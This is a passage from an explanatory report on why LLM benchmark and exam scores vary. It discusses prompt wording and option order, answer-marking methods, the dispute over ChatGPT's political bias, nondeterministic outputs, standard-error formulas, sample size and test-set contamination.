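| Position of the right answer (Zheng and colleagues) | Llama-30B: 41.2% to 68.2% | GPT-3.5: 60.9% to 74.2% |
| Best and worst order for each question (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka) | Not tested | text-davinci-003: gaps of 43 to 74 points; GPT-4: gaps of 13 to 53 points |

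The two models in the first row were marked by different methods, so that comparison is rough. Still, the OpenAI models were steadier in both tests that included an open model, and GPT-4 was steadier than its predecessor. A 76-point swing in a small Llama model does not indicate the likely error in a GPT-4 exam score.

The same caution applies to rankings. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to MMLU could move a model by up to eight places in a ranking of eleven. All eleven were open models, and several had similar scores before the changes. One change that reordered the list was showing the model a single answer option at a time, which is arguably a different test.

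### Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?

Unlike exam questions, questions about a model's opinions have no right answers, so there is no agreed meaning for a higher score. On these questions, the prompt can produce much of the result.

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, concluded that ChatGPT leans towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. They compared the model's own answers with those it gave in the role of an average Democrat and an average Republican, to measure which role its own resembled. They repeated this 100 times, shuffling the statements each time, and also ran several checks, including one with politically neutral questions.

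In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Narayanan and Kapoor put the original study's statements to ChatGPT as open questions. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 84% and answered only 8% directly. GPT-3.5 declined on 53% and answered 39% directly. When they made the models pick one of the options, both gave a direct answer about 80% of the time. In the original study, the model never declined. Its prompt asked for a list of answers in a fixed format, with no explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that OpenAI had trained its models to comply with such requests because other software often depends on the output.

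They also objected that the study had tested text-davinci-003, not ChatGPT. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, described the model as "version 3.5". Both can be true, since text-davinci-003 belongs to the GPT-3.5 family, but ChatGPT's users were talking to a different model.

A simpler test, which reversed the order of the two parties, was the most damaging. The original prompt asked for the model's own choice, then the average Democrat's, then the average Republican's. AI Snake Oil reports that when another critic, Colin Fraser, put the Republican before the Democrat, the model's "opinions" agreed with the Republicans most of the time. Neither shuffling the statements nor running 100 repetitions could have revealed this, because the parties stayed in the same order. Repetition gives a precise result for one prompt, and generalizing from that result to other prompts is what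 statisticians call the fixed-effect fallacy.

None of this shows that ChatGPT is neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that it might express liberal views to users and said only that the paper provided little evidence of it. The forced answers are some evidence of how the model behaves under that kind of prompt, although few people talk to a chatbot that way. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (2025), a later study by Motoki and his co-authors, still found political leanings in ChatGPT's text and images, but reported that their degree and direction depended on the theme, which is a more cautious and more believable claim than the one from 2023.

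In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) used the dispute to ask whether an evaluation measures something intrinsic to the model or an artifact of the prompt. They suspected that a chatbot's political bias doesn't exist independently of the people who use it. If that's right, no prompt, however carefully worded, would give a single correct answer.

### The case that rigid marking caused most of the variation

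Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have blamed the models for a fault in how their answers were marked. They tested seven models (four small open models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the required reply format.

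For the open models on multiple-choice questions, the researchers first used a common older method that takes the answer option with the highest probability instead of having the model write a reply. This method can fail badly. One template instructs the model to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so the natural next word is "I", and the probabilities of the options at that point may be a poor guide to which one the model would go on to name.

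Hua and colleagues then let the models write their replies and had another model judge whether each matched the answer key. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the older method gave the open model Gemma-2 scores from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to 90%, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, Gemma-2 averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The two small OpenAI models also varied by less than a point.

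The marking method needs to find the answer however the model phrases it. This doesn't require a model judge, and judges also make mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, a program that could recognise equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's.

This argument is strong and probably explains a good part of the earlier results. Sclar and colleagues marked the open models by probabilities and GPT-3.5 by the first words of its reply, the same methods that the argument questions. When Hua and colleagues retested an older Llama-2 model, a better marking method cut its standard deviation from 14 points to 2. But their argument doesn't cover the order of the options, which they never varied. Zheng and colleagues marked replies the same way wherever the right answer stood, so rigid marking can't easily explain why GPT-3.5 did better when the right answer was C.

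Hua and colleagues also had three students mark a sample of the replies by hand, covering 50 questions from each benchmark. Their results are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion. The table lists the three multiple-choice tests from easiest to hardest. The middle columns give the average correlation between the model rankings that different templates produced, where 1 means identical rankings.

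| Test | Four open models, older marking | Same four models, model judge | All seven models, model judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates (Gemma-2, marked by people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |

Gemma-2 was right with some prompt templates and wrong with others on 24 of the 50 questions sampled from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. People marked the replies, so rigid answer matching did not cause this variation. Chance is also an unlikely cause, because the researchers had the model always choose its most probable next word. The remaining 52% of questions, on which the results were consistent, include those the model got wrong every time.

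The ranking figure of 0.90 for GPQA depends on including three stronger commercial models, which probably finish ahead of the small ones whatever the prompt. Among the four open models alone, it is 0.50, so the order of closely matched models still depended a good deal on the template.

Hua and colleagues are right that total scores are steadier than the early papers suggested, at least when the marking is sound, but they go too far in saying that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct. Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, as they did in GPT-4's medical exam answers after the 2023 update, so a steady total is weak evidence that the template doesn't affect which diagnoses a model misses.

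### Newer studies and medical questions

Work from 2026 still finds prompt sensitivity, although none of it contradicts the point about marking. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions, such as requests for code or creative writing, and made ten new versions of each. Alibaba's model Qwen-plus answered them all, and a second model graded the answers from 1 to 100. Even with a model as judge, the grades varied between versions of the same instruction.

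But only some of the versions were paraphrases. Others added irrelevant background, vague wording or typing errors, all of which can make a task harder for a person too. Xie and colleagues describe a "scaling law" in which instructions with higher average grades have more stable grades. At least part of this is arithmetic, because grades that average close to 100 have little room to vary.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Sensitivity was also lower when prompts included worked examples. They split each model's preference for the right answer into contributions from combinations of words. Most of the important contributions changed with the template even when the final answer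 didn't. These changes matter for understanding how models work, but they don't affect an exam score if the answer stays the same.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) warns that minor rephrasing can change clinical advice, but the effects it measured are much milder than the warning suggests. On 100 questions from MedMCQA, a bank of medical exam questions, GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when Alkaeed replaced individual words and to 94.2% when he restructured sentences. The other measures were how closely the replies resembled a reference text and whether they followed the formatting instructions. The main table doesn't report plain accuracy.

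Some of the substitutions also changed the meaning. One replaced "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. A drop in score after such a swap isn't clear evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

Alkaeed's review of earlier work reports similar results for GPT-4. In one study, its score on medical questions stayed at 0.84 despite misspellings, and in another, its accuracy fell by about 2.8% when the answer choices were reordered. Effects this small matter mainly when a score is near the pass mark. But they are averages, and a patient whose question is one of the few where the answer changes is not helped by the model's consistency on the others.

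### What a paper should report about its prompts

A paper should print the full prompt, including the instructions, the option labels and their order, any worked examples and the required form of the answer. It should also say whether the model received the questions one at a time or all together. Motoki and colleagues published their prompts in an appendix, which let critics see that the Democrat always came before the Republican, a flaw they might otherwise have missed.

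Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the prompt. If they reported the best of several, as Bommarito and Katz did, the score is probably a little high. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend checking the chosen prompt on new questions. Prompting techniques borrowed from other papers need the same check, because some of these techniques have failed to replicate.

Finally, a paper should give results for several reasonable prompts. Which summary is most useful depends on the claim. For a general statement about a model's ability, Mizrahi and colleagues suggest the average over prompts. For a product that will always use one fixed prompt, they suggest the best score. They also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between the best and the average:

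combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

On a rhyming task, the open model Vicuna-13B scored 0.74 with its best prompt but only 0.15 on average across prompts. Its combined score, which multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between the best and average scores, is 0.74 × 0.41, or about 0.30. This is a fairer guide than 0.74 to what a user could expect without searching for the best wording.

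Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across prompt formats, but accept that a single format is enough for someone building a system around it. A paper that reports a range should also give the number of prompts tried, because trying more can only widen the range. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Most exam studies could test several prompts with little extra work, since twelve prompts and 200 questions produce 2,400 short replies, which a program can collect through the API. Researchers who have those replies can also report the share of questions that got the same mark under every prompt, as Hua and colleagues did, so that readers can see how much the marks on individual questions changed even when the total score stayed steady.

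## Repeated answers, sample size and the uncertainty of a score

Even when the snapshot, the prompt and the questions stay the same, a score can change between runs because the model may answer some questions differently. A different set of questions on the same subject would also have changed the score. Statistical methods can estimate the size of both kinds of chance variation, which can easily move the score on a 50-question test by ten percentage points in either direction.

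### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes its reply in small pieces called *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a number for every possible next token. The software turns these numbers into probabilities and draws one token at random. If *y*ᵢ is the number for token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

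P(token *i*) = e^(*y*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*y*ⱼ/*T*)

At a temperature of 1, the default in OpenAI's API when these studies ran, the model often picks the second most likely token. As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely token gets almost all of the probability. Many researchers set the temperature to exactly 0 because the software then always picks the most likely token, which should produce the same reply every time.

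In practice the replies still vary because of rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two fours first, it then gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

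A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, a server handles many users' requests together in a *batch*, and the software arranges its additions to suit the size of the batch. A researcher who sends the same question twice can't control how many other people are using the service.

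Others had attributed the variation to the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel parts finish their work. Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got an identical result each time, but changing the batch size changed the result. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a widely used program for running models, also names batch size as the largest source of variation. This is good evidence for open models but indirect evidence for GPT-4, because only OpenAI can inspect its servers.

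Tiny rounding differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature 0 the model therefore wrote a different word, and all the text after it could differ too.

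Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a 2024 mathematics contest with only 30 problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations, equivalent to fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Storing numbers with more digits removed nearly all of the variation on both tests.

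Engineers can make a model fully repeatable, but this usually makes it slower. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) lists two newer methods for reducing the variation, LLM-42 and CoRun, but researchers who use GPT-4 through OpenAI's API can't install them on OpenAI's servers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that engineers shouldn't force identical replies, because the variation is informative. This is at least partly right for evaluation, since a repeatable run lets other people check the score but hides how close the model was to giving another answer.

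### How much ChatGPT's and GPT-4's answers vary

Programming problems show the variation clearly, because a computer can run each answer and compare the results. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sent each of 829 problems to GPT-3.5 five times and ran the five programs on the same tests. The table gives the share of problems for which no test produced the same output from all five programs.

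| Problem set | Number of problems | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 75.8% | 43.6% |
| APPS | 500 | 51.0% | 27.4% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 47.6% | 18.3% |

Agreement among all five programs is a strict requirement. On HumanEval at temperature 1, pairs of programs agreed on an average of 67% of test outputs. But on 39.6% of the HumanEval problems, one of the five programs passed every test and another passed none.

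Once again, the average result hardly changed, even though results on individual problems did. On CodeContests, GPT-3.5's programs passed 16% of the tests at temperature 1 and 15% at temperature 0.

In the same study, lowering the temperature changed GPT-4's results surprisingly little. The share of CodeContests problems with no agreement was 46.1% at temperature 1 and 41.2% at temperature 0, and the text of its programs was about equally similar at both settings. Either GPT-4 gave its top tokens such high probability that temperature made little difference, or the setting didn't take effect. Ouyang and colleagues interpreted the result to mean that GPT-4 was slightly more consistent than GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 and about the same at 0.

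Multiple-choice scores also vary between runs. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave eight sets of questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three open models. They ran every test ten times with the temperature at 0 and a fixed *seed* (the starting number for the software's random choices). On some sets, a model's best and worst runs differed by up to 15 points.

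GPT-4o's results on 100 college mathematics questions, with worked examples in the prompt, were among the least stable. Its median score was 69%. In ten runs, it answered 88 questions correctly at least once, but only 44 of them every time. On a set of simple logic puzzles, by contrast, it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly in all ten runs.

The widest gap that Atil and colleagues report, about 70 points, is between a score that credits a model for any question it got right at least once and a score that credits only questions it got right every time. Neither score came from a single run. Even the 15-point range between the best and worst runs overstates a typical error, since the extremes of ten runs usually lie about three standard deviations apart. That suggests a standard deviation of around 5 points for the most unstable tests.

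Atil and colleagues found that agreement between runs fell as replies grew longer. Ouyang and colleagues found that, at temperature 0, GPT-3.5's programs differed more when the prompt asked it to reason before coding and less when the prompt asked for concise code. A longer reply contains more near-ties between possible next tokens, and two runs can diverge at each one. Repeating runs is therefore more important in a study that asks for step-by-step reasoning than in one that asks for a single letter.

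### One hundred answers to each question

A few runs show that answers vary, but measuring how reliable a model is on a particular question takes many runs. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times with each of four prompts, which produced 79,200 replies per model. They used dated snapshots of both models and set the temperature to 0.

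The team, based at the Wharton School, then tried three rules for deciding when a model "passes" a question: it had to be right all 100 times, at least 90 times, or at least 51 times. The table shows the share of questions passed with two of the prompts, one of which told the model how to phrase its answer. The percentages are approximate because they were calculated by adding the published differences from a 25% guessing rate back to 25%.

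| Right answers needed | GPT-4o, format given | GPT-4o, no format | GPT-4o-mini, format given | GPT-4o-mini, no format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 30.1% | 21.5% | 29.5% | 16.9% |
| 90 of 100 | 36.1% | 30.1% | 32.6% | 23.0% |
| 51 of 100 | 46.7% | 45.7% | 39.1% | 42.2% |

The strictest rule cuts GPT-4o's score from almost half the questions to less than a third. The right rule depends on the use. A hospital that acts on one reply cares about how often that reply is right, while a system that takes the majority answer from several replies can tolerate some errors. Computer scientists often use a much looser rule, *pass@k*, which counts a question as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

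Meincke and colleagues conclude that under the strictest rule neither model did significantly better than random guessing, using a benchmark of 25%. Somebody who guessed afresh each time would get 25% of single answers right but would practically never get 100 in a row, so the benchmark fits only a guesser who picks one answer per question and sticks to it. A model at temperature 0 may do something similar on questions it doesn't understand, so the comparison has some value, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o's consistent right answers came from luck.

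The claim that formatting instructions are "consistently important" is also too broad. Removing them lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points under the strictest rule, but under the majority rule the change was small enough to be due to chance for both models. The instructions mainly made the answers more consistent. Politeness had no clear effect on GPT-4o's total scores, although "Please" scored 61 points higher than "I order you" on one question and 63 points lower on another. Both results come from a list of the largest differences among 198 questions, so they show how much the score on a single question can change but are weak evidence about a typical question.

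### Why more runs can't replace more questions

The uncertainty of an average score has two parts, and repeating a test reduces only one of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out both on the assumption that the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gets question *i* right on one try. If a researcher draws *n* questions and asks each one *K* times, the variance of the average score is

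Var(score) = Var(*p*ᵢ)/*n* + E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]/(*nK*)

Here E is the average over the pool, and the square root of the whole expression is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

The term Var(*p*ᵢ)/*n* comes from the choice of questions. Some questions are easier for the model than others, and a sample may happen to contain too many easy or hard ones. The term E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]/(*nK*) comes from the model's inconsistency in answering the same question. A question adds nothing to this term if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds most if the model is right half the time. The number of runs, *K*, appears only in this second term, so repeating the same questions more times does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

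Miller's example assumes that the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then Var(*p*ᵢ) is 1/12 and E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)] is 1/6, which gives these standard errors:

| Questions | Runs | Total replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

With the same 1,000 replies, asking new questions gives half the error of repeating old ones. Going from ten runs to a hundred takes 9,000 more replies and barely reduces the error. In the Wharton study, which collected 19,800 replies per model with the same prompt, GPT-4o led GPT-4o-mini by about 7 points under the majority rule, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 14.6. The team couldn't establish that the larger model was better because the study had only 198 questions.

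A paper with one run can still give a sound error bar. When *K* is 1, the two terms add up to *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n*, where *μ* is the true average score. This is the textbook variance formula for a percentage, and it already allows for the model's inconsistency. But a single run can't separate the two sources of uncertainty or show which questions the model gets right only sometimes.

Repeated runs can make a paper's error bar too small if the researcher treats every reply as a new question. In the example above, counting ten runs of 100 questions as 1,000 independent answers would give a standard error of 1.6 points, half the correct figure. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question first, then calculating the standard error across the questions.

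More runs are enough only if the claim concerns just the questions on one particular exam paper. The researcher then isn't sampling from a pool, so the first term drops out. But most readers want to know how GPT-4 would do on the next paper.

The formula still applies when the temperature is set to 0, and Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test with the same even spread of probabilities, the model always gives its preferred answer at temperature 0, so each *p*ᵢ becomes 0 or 1. The second term falls to 0, but Var(*p*ᵢ) rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for one run is unchanged, and further runs can no longer reduce it.

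The lower temperature may also change the score. If the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average score is 67% at the normal setting and 75% at temperature 0, because every question with a probability above one half becomes a certain success. In the tests by Ouyang and colleagues the average barely moved, so this isn't always a practical problem. They suggest a low temperature for coding, which is reasonable for a programmer who wants predictable output, but someone measuring a model should use the temperature at which people will use it.

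### What ten, fifty or five hundred questions can show

Early papers and informal tests sometimes use very few questions. Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 right on a task where the known success rate is 50%. Ten fair coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences, and 56 of them contain eight or more heads. Including the equally extreme results of two or fewer heads doubles this to 112, so the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance alone, is about 0.11. That is above the usual significance limit of 0.05, but 9 of 10 would give about 0.02 and count as significant.

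A comparison between two models needs a bigger gap, because both scores are uncertain. If each model answers a separate set of 10 questions and one gets 8 right, the other has to get 2 or fewer for the difference to be significant. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for 8 against 2 and 0.07 for 8 against 3. A difference that isn't significant doesn't show that the models are equally good, because with 10 questions even a large real difference will often go undetected.

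A score of 80% on 50 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. With 500 questions, the interval is about 76% to 83%. Ten times as many questions make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

These intervals matter most near a pass mark. A model that gets 33 of 50 questions right, or 66%, has an interval of about 52% to 78%. If the pass mark is 60%, the model passed that test, but the score doesn't establish that it would usually pass such tests. A score of 58% in a repeat study would be consistent with the first result, even though it is a fail.

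Some published differences between scores are larger than chance would readily explain. In Gilson and colleagues' study, ChatGPT correctly answered 64.4% of 87 medical questions in one set and 44% of 100 in another (p < 0.01), so the second set was harder for the model.

The usual shortcut for a 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that scores follow a bell-shaped curve, which is a fair approximation when there are many questions but a bad one when there are few, especially if the score is near 0% or 100%. For a model that gets 19 of 20 right, the shortcut gives a range of 85% to 105%. For one that gets 10 of 10, it gives 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives 76% to 99% in the first case and 72% to 100% in the second. The other intervals above are also Wilson intervals. Miller's formulas assume a large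 number of questions, so a researcher with 20 or 30 shouldn't apply them without checking.

### Comparing models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, a researcher can compare them question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so the luck in choosing the questions affects both scores similarly and largely cancels out of the difference. Miller calls this a free reduction in uncertainty and recommends comparing models this way whenever the data allow it.

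GPT-4's results on 50 LeetCode programming problems show how much the pairing can matter. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text around the code, the March 2023 snapshot solved 26 problems and the June snapshot solved 35. Treated as two separate samples, these totals give a p-value of roughly 0.1, so the improvement could be chance. The paired p-value is 0.004 if the June snapshot solved nine new problems and failed none that the March snapshot had solved, but about 0.08 if it solved 15 new ones and failed six that March had solved. Because the totals are the same in both cases, readers need the results for each problem to tell which p-value applies.

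In Miller's example of the saving, the two models' question-by-question scores have a correlation of 0.5. The paper puts the reduction in variance at one third, but its own formula gives one half. Because of this error, Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, when the correct number is about 730. The advice to aim for 1,000 is still sensible, because the example leaves out the model's run-to-run variation.

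With that variation included and the slip corrected, a 198-question test with one answer per question can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points. Ten answers per question reduce this to about 7 points, so repeated runs are worth having when a test can't be made longer. On a test of this size, many small gaps between neighbouring models don't reliably show which model is better.

Related questions, by contrast, increase the uncertainty. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to calculate *clustered* standard errors, which allow for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the simple one, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.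 On a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in ten languages, the clustered error was almost double the simple one.

Medical exams often attach several questions to one patient, so the same correction applies. It also applies when researchers ask one question in several forms, as Kung and colleagues did with the American licensing exam. Their three versions of 350 questions are not 1,050 independent tests of the model.

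### An error bar for one prompt and one kind of question

Even a correct error bar covers only the kinds of variation that the study sampled. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, tested this on GPT-4 with simple tasks whose answers a computer can check. One task was to count how often the first of two words appeared in a list. They used 500 random lists for each condition, a far larger sample than most exam studies have.

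The original version used the words "mango" and "peach", each equally likely to appear, and put the question before the list. The researchers then changed one thing at a time.

| List length | Original version | "Airedale" and "aspidistra" | "Mango" made more common (70%) | List before question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 21.0% |

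For lists of 20 words, the usual formula gives GPT-4's original counting score a margin of error of 4.4 points, or a range of 44% to 53%. But its accuracy fell below 30% with different words and rose above 76% when the list came first. The original test used the same wording and the same two words for all 500 lists, so the margin of error couldn't reflect the effect of changing either.

Multiplication was just as uneven. GPT-4 multiplied two-digit numbers perfectly but got only 3.2% of products right when both numbers had four digits. With one two-digit and one four-digit number, its accuracy was 69% or 80% depending on which came first (p ≈ 0.0001), although the order doesn't change the answer.

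Ball and colleagues call this the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the same mistake as in the 2023 study of ChatGPT's political bias. The psychologist Herbert Clark described it in 1973, building on an example from 1964. Suppose one experimenter picks some nouns and verbs and finds that people spell the nouns better, and another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results may be statistically significant, and more volunteers would make both more precise. But neither shows anything about nouns and verbs in general, because each experimenter treated the selected words as if they represented all nouns and verbs.

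The variance formula can also account for the choice of prompt. If a study uses *J* prompts drawn at random from the reasonable ones, and scores vary between prompts with variance *τ*², the variance of the overall score gains a further term of roughly *τ*²/*J*. Extra questions and extra runs don't reduce that term, and a researcher who uses a single prompt can't estimate it. This is why Ball and colleagues describe the usual margin of error as only a lower bound. The conference checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a request for authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture, so readers can at least tell what the bars leave out.

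The paper on counting gives two different temperatures, 0.7 and 0.9, for the same trials and doesn't name the model snapshot. It compares only two wordings of the counting question, too few to estimate how much wording matters in general. Ball and colleagues asked the model for a direct answer, without reasoning or tools, and counting may be especially hard for this kind of model. They accept that the effect could be larger, smaller or negligible on other tasks.

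An exam contains hundreds of different questions, so it already samples many subjects and phrasings, and newer models' total scores usually vary little when a researcher changes the instructions. The counting results are strong evidence against saying that GPT-4 "can count to a given accuracy", but much weaker evidence that a score on a long and varied exam is wrong by tens of points.

### When the aim is to be right every time

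Newer models answer easy questions correctly so often that an average score can hide the remaining failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related ones. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models.

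The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a family of related prompts counted only if the model succeeded consistently across the prompts and repeated attempts, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. When one success per family was enough, all five reached 100%, which shows that they could do every kind of task in the test but not reliably.

Part of the fall from 97% to 86% would occur even if the model's errors were independent, because a model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent attempts would get all four right only 89% of the time. The stricter score summarizes performance differently, and a lower value isn't by itself evidence of a weakness that the average missed. It is the better summary for a task that a computer will repeat thousands of times without supervision, where even a 3% failure rate means about 30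 errors in every thousand runs.

The 86% also does not estimate how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result is limited evidence about text-only exams. The 544 prompts form only 136 families, so a consistency score of 86% for one model has a margin of error of about 6 points.

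## Test questions the model had seen and questions unlike real use

Adding questions makes a score more precise, but it doesn't help if the model saw the questions during training or if they differ from the work the study's conclusion is about. Questions seen in training usually make a model look better than it is, while questions unlike the real work can make it look better or worse.

### How test questions get into training data

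*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model that has seen an item may recall the answer instead of working it out. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a direct test in which researchers trained the small model GPT-2 from scratch with and without material from four test sets. The added material improved GPT-2's results on all four.

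Test questions probably get into training data mainly through the open web, where developers collect text in bulk. The web contains old exam papers, answer keys and forum discussions of both. The programming site Codeforces, for example, publishes competitors' solutions after each contest, and people copy its problems to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Some test makers put a *canary string* in their files, a unique marker that lets developers find the files and leave them out, but this works only if developers look for it. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* that BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had a canary string in every file and still ended up in GPT-4's training data.

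Researchers can also leak their own questions. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, so an exam pasted into the website can reach a later model even if the exam was never published. By one estimate, researchers exposed about 4.7 million test samples to OpenAI's models this way.

A test can lose its value even if nobody trains on its questions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that developers who spend years trying to raise their scores on a popular test end up with methods that suit that test. The effect resembles contamination, but searching the training data would not reveal it.

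### Looking for contamination when the training data are secret

A developer can search its own training data for long strings of text that also appear in a test. OpenAI searched GPT-4's data for shared strings of 50 characters. According to Ravaut and colleagues, it found high overlap with HumanEval, the set of programming problems, but concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's overall results. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the search, because the company keeps the data secret. String matching also misses reworded or translated questions.

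Outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's replies. One method is to hide an answer option and ask the model to fill it in. Most options could have been worded in many ways, so an exact match suggests that the model has seen the question. OpenAI's models reproduced the hidden option exactly more than half the time on MMLU, the test covering 57 subjects. Some of those matches may be guesses, since a model shown 10, 20 and 30 can infer that the missing option is 40. A failure to reproduce the text proves even less, because the training that turns a model into an assistant can stop it from reciting memorised text.

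Other methods use the probabilities that the model gives to each token of a text. If the model has seen the text before, few of the tokens should surprise it. A popular method called Min-K% Prob takes the least likely tokens, usually the bottom 20%, and averages the logarithms of their probabilities:

score = average of log *p*(token | preceding text) over the least likely 20% of tokens

Suppose a text has ten tokens. If the two least likely have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is about −3.9. If they have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, it is about −1.4, which is stronger evidence that the model has seen the text. The method also gives high scores to unseen texts made up of common words.

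On one set of Wikipedia texts, Min-K% Prob scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of seen and unseen texts. But much of the apparent success of such methods seems to come from comparing old texts with new ones. Ravaut and colleagues report that a program that only counted words could also separate the old texts from the new ones well, because vocabulary changes over time. When researchers removed that clue, several such methods scored below 0.6. Outsiders can't apply Min-K% Prob to GPT-4, because OpenAI's API doesn't return the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt.

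The remaining option is to compare familiar questions with questions the model is unlikely to have seen. This works on any model, but the two sets must be equally hard.

### GPT-4 on coding problems from before and after its cutoff

Most of the first GPT-4's training data dated from before September 2021. In March 2023, Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. Narayanan and Kapoor described perfect results on coding problems from before 5 September 2021 and zero on later ones. For the legal and medical exams, they said nobody could be sure whether the model had seen the questions.

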